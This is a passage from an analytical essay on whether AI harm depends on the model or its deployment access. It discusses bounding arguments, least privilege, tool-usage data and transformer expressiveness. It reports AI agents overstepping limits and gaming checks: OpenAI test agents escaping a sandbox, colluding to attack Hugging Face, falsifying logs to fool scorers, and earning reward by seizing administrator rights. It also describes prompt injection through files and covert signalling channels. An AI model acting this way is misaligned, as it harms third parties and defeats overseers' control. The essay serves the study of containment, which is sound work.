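The comparison also shows how much engineers need to know about their components. A storage designer can look up how often a disk fails and work out how many copies of the data to keep. Snover concedes that AI models come with no such figures, and he considers producing them the field's most important unsolved problem. McDermid and colleagues likewise want developers to test how a model tends to fail and report the results to downstream engineers. For example, a driving system trained on one country's roads might misread another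 country's signs. They also warn that a safeguard built on the same underlying model as the system it protects may fail at the same time and for the same reason.

Safety engineering therefore strongly supports the claim that nobody can judge a model's risk without knowing its context, but not the claim that an assessor who knows the context can ignore the model. McDermid and colleagues propose a combined safety case, with one part for the system and another for the general-purpose model inside it.

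### The bounding argument

One argument for restricting access doesn't require knowing anything about the model. Snover illustrates it with an app from the television comedy *Silicon Valley* that takes a picture as input and outputs either "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". Even if the app used a superintelligent model, the worst the model could do would be to mislabel food.

In general, suppose every effect an agent has on the world passes through a fixed set of actions, and the agent can take only a limited number of them in the period that matters. Let S be the set of all the sequences of actions it is able to take, and let D(s) be the most harm that sequence s could do. The model's only influence is to select one sequence from S, so

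H(m, a) ≤ L(a) = the largest value of D(s) for any s in S.

L(a) does not depend on the model m. A more capable model may find a sequence closer to the worst one, but it cannot cause more harm than the worst sequence would.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the accounts department's agent has only one tool, which pays suppliers. The payment service rejects any payment above £2,000 and allows no more than five payments a day. Every seven days, an accountant checks the payments and can stop the agent. Between checks, the agent can misdirect at most £2,000 × 5 × 7 = £70,000. This limit is the same for a small model that misreads invoices and a highly capable one that misdirects payments deliberately. The firm can calculate it from the payment limits and the time between checks, without testing the model.

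The argument is sound only if the list of actions is complete, the limits hold, and nobody who reads the output acts on the model's behalf.

It is hard for an assessor to account for everything an interface allows. If each payment carries a free-text reference, the agent can also send short messages to suppliers, and the £70,000 figure excludes the consequences of those messages. Even the hot dog app could be used to send messages, because 1,000 verdicts carry 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters to someone who knows how to decode them. The assessor must also consider sequences of actions. With 20 possible actions and 10 steps, there are about 10 trillion sequences, too many to examine one by one. A cap on total spending avoids this problem because it applies to every sequence.

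The second premise fails if a model can bypass a limit, as agents have sometimes done. A restriction that works only because the current model is too weak to find its flaws may fail when the firm installs a more capable model.

The third premise fails in an ordinary chat window. The model can only display text there, but a reader can paste a command into a terminal, transfer money or follow a laboratory procedure. If D(s) counts everything readers might do in response, L(a) includes whatever harm those people could do with the best possible advice. The inequality is still true, but it rules out very little, and the quality of the actual advice depends on the model. In Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example, for instance, the fraudster supplies the harmful attachment and sends the email.

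The bound is also loose when a tool is broad. A command line lets an agent run almost any program on a machine, so L(a) covers everything the agent can do with that machine and the passwords stored on it. The argument is therefore most useful for agents with a few narrow tools.

### Excess authority and least privilege

Agents often have more authority than their tasks need, and *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* treats this as the fundamental problem. A tool is over-privileged if it can do more than the task needs, as when a firm gives an agent a full command line just to read a few files.

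Some of the excess comes from the environment rather than the tool, and the paper calls this ambient authority. In one scenario, an agent reviews code on a machine that also stores access keys for other services. An attacker edits a documentation file to suggest commands to run as part of the review. The agent runs them, and they send the keys to the attacker's server. Every program works as designed. A list of the agent's tools would include only "run a command", not the other services the agent can reach.

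In a second scenario, the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment with few permissions, but it can start the automated pipeline that tests the company's software and releases it to customers. The pipeline has its own, much broader permissions. A malicious comment in the code could lead the agent to start a release that nobody approved. To calculate L(a) here, an assessor must include everything the pipeline can do.

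The standard remedy is the principle of least privilege, under which each user or program should have only the permissions its task requires. A firm might replace the command line with a tool that reads files in one folder, or remove the access keys from the machine. If an agent serves many employees, the firm can make it act with the permissions of the person asking, so no one can use it to open files they could not open themselves.

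*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* also reports a small experiment in which an agent running GPT-5.1 had five tools to read files, write files, run commands, send web requests and start a pipeline. The agent ran through each of four scenarios ten times before any safeguards were added. A run counted as unsafe if the agent went beyond its task, for instance by using a privileged tool it did not need or by reading a secret.

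- In 40% of runs, the agent used the command line when the file tools would have been enough.
- In 90%, it followed instructions that an attacker had hidden in a file.
- In all ten runs of each of the other two scenarios, it exposed secrets, either through the environment or through a pipeline script.

These results show that excess authority can lead to unsafe behaviour without any software flaw. They cannot show that the model is unimportant, because the experiment tested only one model. In six of the ten runs of the first scenario, the agent stayed within its task even though it had access to the command line. A different model might have done so more often or less often, but this difference between models would not matter if the command line were removed.

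Least privilege has drawbacks. A coding agent may need a command line, and a sandbox can block legitimate work. Requiring a person to approve each risky action slows the agent down, and people who get many requests may start to approve them without much thought. The permissions that raise L(a) are often the ones that make an agent useful, so firms have a reason to grant them.

### The tools that agents have

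Evidence on public tools suggests that agents are quickly gaining broad ones. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, studied 177,436 public tools. All of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from November 2024 for connecting agents to other software. A developer writes a small program called an MCP server, which offers one or more tools to any agent that connects. A calendar server, for example, might have one tool that reads appointments and another that creates them.

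Stein searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star. He added servers from a public registry called Smithery, which brought the total to 73,338 candidates. After removing duplicates, projects that were not servers, and servers with no clearly defined tools, he had 19,388 servers created up to February 2026.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then sorted the tools by their direct effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending cryptocurrency. To check its labels, fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time. Stein estimated usage from downloads, which he could match to 3,854 of the servers.

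| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Developers have published more tools for reading than for acting, but users mostly download servers that can act. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among servers from registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or a whole computer, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers involved tools that act.

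Downloads are a rough measure of use because they count installations, not tool calls by agents. Stein's method also treats one installation of a server as one use of every tool on it, and download counts exclude private tools and servers that users connect to remotely. Stein warns that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out. Software and IT tools make up 67% of the tools in the collection, and most action tools support medium-stakes work such as editing files. Finance is an exception. The number of servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

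From earlier research, Stein identifies five changes in agents' tools that increase risk:

- from perception to action;
- from constrained settings, such as a single service, to unconstrained ones, such as the open web;
- from low-stakes to high-stakes tasks;
- from small-scale use to use across many kinds of work and many countries;
- from tools that people write to tools that AI systems help to write.

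By the last measure, the share of new servers showing signs of AI assistance in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Agents that write their own tools could add to the list of possible actions after someone has assessed it.

The study measures how far agents can act rather than harm, so it cannot test whether these five attributes predict harm better than a model's capability does. Stein also gives the model a large role. In his account, tools define which actions an agent can take, while the agent's ability to pursue complex goals depends on its model, context window and memory. The model also determines how prone the agent is to misaligned behaviour, which can become a harmful act only if the tools allow it.

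The trend towards general-purpose tools weakens the bounding argument in practice. A tool that transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious worst case, which a firm can cap. A browser can download a file the user needs or a piece of malware, and permission to browse covers both. Stein suggests that future systems could base permission on the context of each call. He also suggests that developers and regulators could require a person to authenticate actions such as large transfers. Context-based permission would need software that can judge context, the same difficulty that Narayanan and Kapoor found in the model.

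### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues have turned the view that access determines harm into a procedure for governments and firms that want to prevent loss of control. They would review an agent's deployment context, then its affordances, then its permissions.

A deployment context combines an environment with a use. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction there could do severe damage and spread faster than people can respond. Their examples are critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research. A model that transcribes old documents for an army and one that helps the same army select targets share an environment, but only the second is in a high-stakes context. Stix and colleagues would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

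For each affordance, the reviewer asks whether the task needs it and lists every action it would make possible. For example, a tool that creates cloud accounts could let an agent give itself more computing resources or raise its own privileges. If the task needs the affordance, the reviewer uses permissions to limit it. The reviewer also considers how much oversight each permission removes, since an agent that is allowed to run any code can act without its user knowing. Stix and colleagues recommend repeating the review at set intervals and whenever the risks change.

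They accept that a framework based on capabilities would be "intuitive and ideal", but they think nobody can build a workable one yet. Experts disagree about which capabilities an AI system would need to escape control. The *International AI Safety Report* includes persuasion and offensive cyber skills, for example, while the EU's code of practice lists some items that are closer to behaviours, such as resisting changes to its goals. Experts also disagree about what each capability consists of. Many worry about systems that survive and spread autonomously, but some doubt that such a system would have to copy itself. There is also no agreement on the level at which a capability becomes dangerous. Anthropic sets one threshold for AI research at fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher, whereas Google DeepMind asks whether a model has substantially sped up AI progress. Capabilities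 may also combine, which separate thresholds do not usually account for.

This is a sound reason to restrict access now, because a firm can remove an unnecessary tool without waiting for researchers to agree on a threshold. But disagreement about which capabilities are dangerous is not evidence that capabilities matter less than tools, and Stix and colleagues do not claim that it is. Under their procedure, reviewers must allow for future systems that manipulate people into granting them more affordances and permissions, which requires some estimate of how persuasive a system is.

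They expect the framework to face two problems in the longer term. First, restrictions make an agent less useful, so competition between firms and between countries will push people to relax them, including in high-stakes settings, and people may choose a larger L(a). Second, more advanced systems may persuade or compel people to grant them more access, or find a way round the restrictions that nobody foresaw, so the calculated L(a) may no longer be a true limit.

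### The reply that safety is sometimes a model property

Cullen O'Keefe answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He agrees with several of their points but rejects their general rule. He argues that some safety measures work best on the model and others on the system or its deployment. In his view, choosing between them takes skill and careful thought, and blanket statements that exclude either kind do not help.

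The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor say that defences against misuse must "primarily" be outside the model, but they also want models to refuse some requests. O'Keefe says that safety is "sometimes" a property of the model. Neither side denies that context affects harm. O'Keefe disputes the inference from "harm depends on context" to "work on the model is unlikely to help". The inference fails because harm can depend on both the model and its context, so changing either one may reduce it.

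His reply does not refute the inequality in the bounding argument, but it is strongest where the argument's premises fail, most clearly with open-weight models. A developer that publishes a model's weights no longer controls the action list or the limits. As *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* explains, anyone with malicious aims can remove the weights from the surrounding software, so safeguards must be in the weights themselves. The relevant quantity is then the largest value of H(m, a) over every a that a user can build or buy, and the developer can lower it only by changing m. *Deep Ignorance* proposes one way to do this: filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Such a safeguard must also survive further training by users.

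Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that what matters is how much risk a model adds to what people can already do without it. They call this marginal risk, and they helped write a framework for measuring it. In 2024 they judged that open models added little risk in finding software vulnerabilities automatically but a substantial amount in producing sexual images of people without their consent. They also thought that open and closed release might not differ much in safety overall. The case against model-level safeguards would then depend on how much risk a particular model adds, which depends on how capable the model is.

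O'Keefe's point also applies to closed models when the danger is expert advice, because the reader acts on the text and restricting the model's tools does not prevent that. The point is much weaker for the accounts agent with its £70,000 limit, because the firm keeps control of the interface and the payment service enforces the caps. A better-behaved model would lose less money on average, but the worst case would be the same.

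## The view that capable models widen their own access

An agent may gain access beyond the tools it starts with. It can find a password, ask a person for access, or exploit a flaw in the software that confines it. People who hold this view accept that an interface can limit harm, but they argue that the limit holds only while the agent stays inside the interface, and that more capable models are better at getting out.

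In the earlier notation, a safe bound on harm must cover every interface in R(m, a), the collection that model m could reach from a:

H(m, a) ≤ the largest value of L(a′) for any a′ in R(m, a).

If a model cannot get beyond interface a, the bound on the harm it can cause is L(a), which is the same for every model. A stronger model that can reach more interfaces may have a higher bound, even though nobody has changed a setting.

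Suppose the firm gives its accounts agent a command line to tidy old project files. One file contains an administrator's password, which can be used to remove the caps on payments. A weak model reads the file and moves it to the right folder. A strong model could recognise the password, work out what it controls, remove the caps and empty an account holding £2 million. The firm's calculation of £70,000 therefore holds only for the weak model.

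The gap between contextual and reachable capability depends on the openings a model has as well as its skill. An opening such as a web browser can extend even a weak model's abilities, as the calculator example from Sharkey and colleagues illustrates. The third position therefore predicts only that when two models have the same openings, the more capable one can extend its abilities further.

People who hold this view also have to explain why a model would use a chance to widen its access. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that extra resources or freedom of action can help a system complete a task even if neither is its final goal. They add that this does not mean every capable system will seek them.

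### The debate over oracles and tools

The argument is older than language-model agents. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that developers could avoid much of the danger from advanced AI by building "tools". His example was Google Maps, which works out a route, displays it and lets the driver decide whether to follow it. A related proposal was the "oracle", a system that only answers questions.

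In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered oracles the easiest kind of advanced system to contain, because they only answer questions. But a sufficiently persuasive oracle might talk the person reading its answers into giving it more access. Restricting it to "yes" or "no" would make this harder, but would also remove most of its usefulness.

Bostrom's objection to tools was that a powerful search for solutions can find ones that its designers would not have allowed. In an experiment he described, researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal, without a capacitor, a part that seemed indispensable. The winning circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers. The search selected circuits only by their score, but it found a resource that nobody had listed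 as part of the experiment.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made a different case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that agents would have an economic advantage because they do not have to wait for a person to approve each step. He also expected agents to become better even at answering questions, because they can choose what to read, which software to run and how long to think. If he is right, firms will not keep capable models as oracles for long.

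Stein found that action tools make up a growing share of downloads, which fits the first argument. This finding is not evidence for or against Bostrom's claim that a model confined to answering questions could get out. That claim depends on what ways there are to get from a narrow interface to a wider one.

### Code, persuasion and new tools

A model can widen its access most directly by running code. Stein gives the example of a user's Google Drive, which ChatGPT can read through a dedicated tool, through a browser with the user's login details, or by running code with the right access token. Removing the dedicated tool leaves the other two ways available. How much access a model gains from permission to run code therefore depends partly on how well it programs.

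A model can also act through people. Stein notes that an agent with only reasoning tools can deceive users but cannot act itself. If the deception works, the user may act for it. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Oxford, found that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The donation result matters most here because it measures actions as well as stated beliefs. It still falls short of Bostrom's scenario, because deciding whether to donate is unlike deciding whether to hand over an administrator's password, and an employee who guards a system can refuse every request as a matter of policy.

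The third route is for the agent to build its own tools. Coding agents routinely write harmless ones, such as a script that saves ten steps. The same ability lets an agent turn one brief success, such as a single connection to the internet, into a program that other agents can reuse.

All three routes appeared in the most serious of the 2026 incidents, although most of the persuasion was between agents.

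### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a known software flaw and retrieve a string of data as proof. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that its customers' agents run under.

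Each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access, but it could install software from an internal package repository whose server could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had been leaving one another notes on the repository since May, and some had used it to get online. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over it. After their activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the repository, withdrew a shared credential, blocked the flaw it had found and restricted the requests agents could make. Testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to exchange messages and another to reach the internet.

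*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and the three spent six days on OpenAI's premises. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used the improvised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

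Between 10 and 13 July, the agents used login credentials that people had accidentally exposed online, together with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. OpenAI reports these outcomes:

- agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine;
- they downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data;
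- they went from one compromised server to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

Hugging Face cut off the attackers' access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July. It found no effect on its customers' data.

The agents were trying to pass the test. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and their chains of thought show that they expected a second check on how they had obtained each flag. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about that check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include it, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Much as Sienicki and Sienicki describe, the agents sought access because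 they thought it would help them reach an ordinary goal.

The agents also built tools as they worked, including shared programs for reaching the internet and a channel for sending instructions to servers they had compromised. One program made an agent's log show a different command from the one the agent had actually run. Wijk and colleagues found it in use in about 7% of the transcripts. The uses they found were small tests intended to fool an automated scorer, and setting up the program left visible traces. Even so, a limit that relies on a person checking the agent's records is weaker if the agent can alter them.

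Agents also influenced one another. One stopped before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, noting that its task did not cover those systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first ran the code. Agents also asked for access to private datasets, and a few got access to some of them. When one proposed emailing a dataset's owner, another objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access.

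Wijk and colleagues had too many transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, including one of the models involved in the attack. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, though they say it withheld nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. They did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so that part of the account comes from OpenAI alone.

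### Incidents at Anthropic and AISI

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that month that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that the test environments had been misconfigured. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

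AISI had a similar incident while testing models from both companies. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. On 28 July it noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that the investigation covered 122 runs and found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of them, about 8%. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

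AISI wrote in its technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), that the attempts failed and, to the best of its knowledge, caused no real-world harm. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI nevertheless found the behaviour more severe than it had anticipated and saw signs of possible deception.

### Whether open environments were the cause

Someone who thinks that access determines harm can explain much of this record, especially AISI's incident, without mentioning the models' skill. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they could reach strangers' systems without widening their access. Out-Law reports that nobody had explicitly told them what they must not do online. AISI listed five possible contributing factors, including the disabled safeguards and the internet access. Because the agents' actions went beyond the task AISI had set, they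 are evidence about propensity, but they show little about whether a capable model can escape a closed environment.

The evidence from Anthropic's case is mixed. A configuration error let the models reach real organisations over the network, and a correct configuration might have prevented all three breaches. But the models still had to break into the organisations' systems, which a less skilled model might have failed to do.

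The attack on Hugging Face is the hardest case for the access view to explain, since OpenAI had set limits and the agents broke through them. The view still has a good deal of support. The sandbox had a path to the internet through a shared server. In late May, an internal team had seen agents using the message board and getting online, but the people handling the July outage did not know how significant this was. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's current system for monitoring agents' chains of thought, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

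Some limits also held. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent obtained temporary credentials for a Hugging Face server and tried to use them to read secrets from the wider cluster, but was denied access. Other agents lost their access when Hugging Face revoked its keys. After the attack, OpenAI removed the package repository from the research environment and at first blocked all outbound connections. So an environment can be cut off from the internet, though this makes it less useful for tasks that depend on installing software.

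This shows that a better interface could have prevented the attack, but not that OpenAI could have calculated the right L(a) beforehand. The agents used flaws that neither OpenAI nor the repository's developer knew about, so no list of permitted actions would have included them. The sandbox was nominally the same for every model, but whether it contained an agent depended on whether that agent could find the flaws.

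OpenAI's repairs are the clearest evidence for the third position. On 5 and 6 July, engineers closed the route they had discovered, and agents found another within days. The repair reduced the agents' contextual capabilities but left their reachable capabilities largely unchanged. A defender of the access view can answer that OpenAI patched a server it should have disconnected. That criticism is fair, but a defender who makes it also concedes that a limit good enough for one model may not be good enough for the next.

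OpenAI draws much the same lesson in its technical report, which says that no single control should be considered fully reliable and recommends using several independent ones, so that an agent would have to defeat them all. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers believe better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

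### Whether weaker models did less

If the capability reading is right, a weaker model in the same environment would have done less. Two of the incidents seem to support this, but the numbers are hard to interpret.

In the July attack, about 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. These shares cover only the agents involved, so they do not measure how likely an agent on either model was to take part. If OpenAI had launched nineteen times as many agents on the research model as on Sol, the same split would mean that agents on either model were equally likely to join.

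The confirmed actions are more informative. Agents on the research model developed the main attack, while Sol agents mostly reproduced a method or used credentials that others had found. But OpenAI describes the two models as comparable in scale, so these actions don't support a limit based on parameter counts. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be highly persistent and to work with other agents, and the difference in behaviour may come as much from that training as from any difference in skill.

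AISI's figures, 17 actions for Mythos 5 and two for Sol, are also counts rather than rates. Cyber Daily quotes the institute as saying it ran the challenge "122 times across several models". If most of those runs used Mythos 5, it would account for most of the actions even if it were no more likely than Sol to misbehave.

AISI has since made a better comparison, which The Next Web reported in September 2026. The institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a pre-release version of OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra in the same simulated setting. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, were off for Astra. Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. A supply-chain attack reaches its targets through software they trust.

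Astra's rate was more than four and a half times as high in the same simulated setting, so the model evidently matters. But a simulation is not a real company, and the figures only measure how often one kind of attack occurred, so nobody can infer from them how much damage it would do.

The comparison also leaves capability and propensity mixed together. To complete an attack that nobody requested, a model has to start one and then succeed:

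P(completed attack) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt).

Sol's 6.3% could mean that it rarely goes beyond its task but is dangerous when it does, attempting an attack in 6.3% of runs and succeeding every time. It could also mean that Sol often goes beyond its task but usually fails, attempting an attack in 63% of runs and succeeding in a tenth of them. Astra's higher rate could come from more frequent attempts, more success per attempt, or both. Researchers can separate these factors by recording attempts as well as successes, or by telling both models to carry out the attack and measuring how often each succeeds.

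In the July transcripts, agents running the same model with the same access differed in their propensity to attack. Of the 533 agents that were using the message board before the main attack, more than 90% soon joined in. Others refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Lack of access cannot explain the refusals, because these agents could read the same messages and use the same tools as those that took part.

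Circumstances also affected how agents behaved. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board the more effort they spent on reasoning. An agent with a solvable task would have had less reason to look for a way out, even if it was just as able to find one.

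Training can make a model both better at getting around restrictions and more likely to try. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that agents probed systems outside their tasks more often as training went on, and sometimes earned a reward for it. One agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but its interface had no setting for this. It gained administrator rights on the machine, changed the timestamp and received the reward.

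After the attack, OpenAI tested how often a model compromised outside systems during ExploitGym tasks, first with the plain prompts it uses for research and then with the system prompt and harness it gives customers. In preliminary results, the customer setup could reduce the rate to less than a hundredth of its level with the research prompts. This drop is larger than the difference between Astra and Sol, although the two comparisons measured different things.

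The result gives some support to looking beyond the model for safety, but it does not restore the access view's bound on harm. OpenAI measured how often the model went out of bounds, not what it could reach if it tried. Part of the improvement may come from the harness closing off some actions. Any part that comes from the prompt depends on the model continuing to follow instructions, and in July a message from another agent was enough to change one agent's decision.

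None of these comparisons includes a small model. Even Sol, the weaker model in AISI's simulation, could reproduce an attack on Hugging Face's production servers. The incidents therefore show that some highly capable models can get past limits that careful engineers believed would hold, but not how quickly that ability declines in less capable models, or whether a model with a few billion parameters would have stayed inside OpenAI's sandbox.

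## Whether memory and tools lift a small network's ceiling in theory

The capacity view relies partly on the limit to how much arithmetic a network can do in a single forward pass. Computer scientists have worked out what one pass can compute, and how that changes when the same network can write notes, reread them and call other programs. Most of their theorems concern what a network could do with perfectly chosen weights. They can show whether a ceiling exists in principle, but not how close a trained model comes to it.

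### What one pass can compute

A Boolean circuit takes bits, passes them through simple gates and produces one bit, which stands for yes or no. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, so it measures how many steps must happen one after another. Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so theorists study families of circuits, with one circuit for every input length n.

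TC0 is the class of yes-or-no problems that such a family can solve if:

- the depth stays constant as n grows;
- the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n;
- each gate computes NOT, AND, OR or majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1;
- every gate except NOT can take any number of inputs.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all language models, can solve only problems in TC0 if it has a fixed number of layers and answers in one pass. The proofs translate each part of a layer into a small circuit of constant depth, so a fixed number of layers also has constant depth. The translation needs majority gates because attention, which combines information from different positions in the text, averages up to n numbers.

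These proofs allow the precision of the network's arithmetic to grow in proportion to the logarithm of n. With a fixed number of bits, a single pass can solve only problems in AC0, which is the same class without majority gates. AC0 circuits provably cannot decide whether most of their inputs are 1s.

Most theorists believe that graph connectivity lies outside TC0. The task is to decide, given a list of points and the links between them, whether a route leads from one named point to another. An intruder faces this problem when working out whether a chain of machines connects a receptionist's laptop to the payroll server. Nobody has proved that TC0 excludes it, but if TC0 circuits could solve it, they could also solve every problem a computer can solve with working memory that grows only logarithmically with the input, which would surprise most researchers.

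The limit matters less for inputs of realistic size. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) cites a proof that a transformer can solve graph connectivity in one pass if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Roughly, this works because a search can double its range in each round, from routes of one link to routes of two, four and eight, so 20 rounds cover more than a million links. If each round took two layers, a 40-layer transformer would be deep enough for a network of a million machines. The TC0 result therefore concerns inputs that grow without limit, and does not show that a given model must fail on a given company's network.

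### What chain of thought adds

With chain of thought, the number of consecutive steps grows with the length of the answer. In the connectivity problem, the model can list the machines it can reach from the laptop, then the machines it can reach from those, and continue until it finds the payroll server or runs out of new machines. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect results on how much different lengths of reasoning add:

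| Tokens of reasoning for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | Only problems that a computer can solve in about n² steps |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can solve |

All five rows assume precision that grows with log n, and the rows for n tokens and for powers of n also assume a simplified form of attention. Polynomial time means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and theorists usually treat problems that meet this standard as solvable in reasonable time. A short chain of thought adds little by this measure. For an input of a million tokens, log n is about 20, so a few dozen tokens of reasoning would leave the model within TC0.

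The bound on the work a model can do in one pass therefore doesn't set a fixed limit on the work it can do over a whole answer, which depends on how many tokens it can write and still use.

### A fixed rule table with a tape

The last row of the table refers to Turing machines, which are a mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a fixed set of rules, a tape divided into cells, and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. At each step, the machine's current state and the symbol under the head determine which symbol it writes, which direction the head moves and which state comes next. Given enough tape and time, some Turing machine can compute anything that an ordinary computer can. Theorists call a system Turing complete if it can do the same.

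A small example shows why the tape matters. Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*, use the task of checking whether two strings of 0s and 1s, separated by a # sign, are the same. The following table does this with eight states, starting in "Pick" at the left end of the tape:

| State | Rule |
|---|---|
| Pick | At a 0 or 1, change it to x, move right and go to "Carry 0" or "Carry 1" to match. At #, move right and go to "Final check". |
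| Carry 0, Carry 1 | Move right as far as #, step past it and go to "Compare 0" or "Compare 1". |
| Compare 0, Compare 1 | Move right past any x. If the next symbol matches the one carried, change it to x and go to "Return". Otherwise answer no. |
| Return | Move left as far as #, step past it and go to "Rewind". |
| Rewind | Move left to the nearest x, step right and go to "Pick". |
| Final check | Move right past any x. At a blank cell answer yes, and at a 0 or 1 answer no. |

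On the tape 01#01, the machine marks the first 0, stores it in its state, moves past the # and marks the matching 0, which leaves x1#x1. It does the same with the 1, which leaves xx#xx, and answers yes after a final check. On 01#00, it reaches xx#x0, finds a 0 instead of a 1, and answers no. The same eight states work for strings of any length, although comparing two strings of 100 symbols takes roughly 20,000 moves.

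Without a tape, the machine reads the input once from left to right and can keep information only in its current state. Suppose it has fewer than 2^n states. There are 2^n possible first strings of length n, so two different ones, u and u′, must leave the machine in the same state. It then gives the same answer for both whenever the rest of the input is the same. If the second string is u, the right answer is yes after u and no after u′, so the machine gets one wrong. For strings of 100 symbols, a table without a tape needs at least 2^100 states, or about 10^30.

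That number exaggerates the practical difference. A device with 2^100 states needs only 100 bits of working memory, which any computer has. Zubić and colleagues prove more generally that if a tool has a fixed, finite memory and a simple interface, a model can do without it by adding about as many bits of working memory as the tool has. Such a tool may save effort but does not make any new kind of problem solvable. Every real disk is finite, so in this strict sense no real disk does either. But a 16-gigabyte disk holds 128 billion bits, and a model without it would have to keep all of them in its own working memory.

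Their theorems cover recurrent models, which carry forward a fixed-size summary of what they have read. Transformers can look back at the text itself, so results about them need separate proofs.

### Whether one fixed transformer is Turing complete

Two papers reach apparently opposite conclusions about transformers. Li and Wang prove that a transformer of constant size (the number of parameters times the bits in each) can simulate any Turing machine on inputs of any length if its context window is long enough. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that no single transformer with fixed precision can do this, but that an agent with memory and simple tools can.

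Li and Wang's construction treats the context window as a queue. Each token stores one symbol from the Turing machine's tape together with the machine's state. Attention retrieves the symbol from the oldest token in the window and the state from the newest. The rest of the network applies the rule table to produce the next token, which joins the end of the queue, and the oldest token drops out. One layer with one attention head is enough. The window has to be about as long as the stretch of tape the machine uses, whereas earlier proofs needed a window that grew with the machine's running time.

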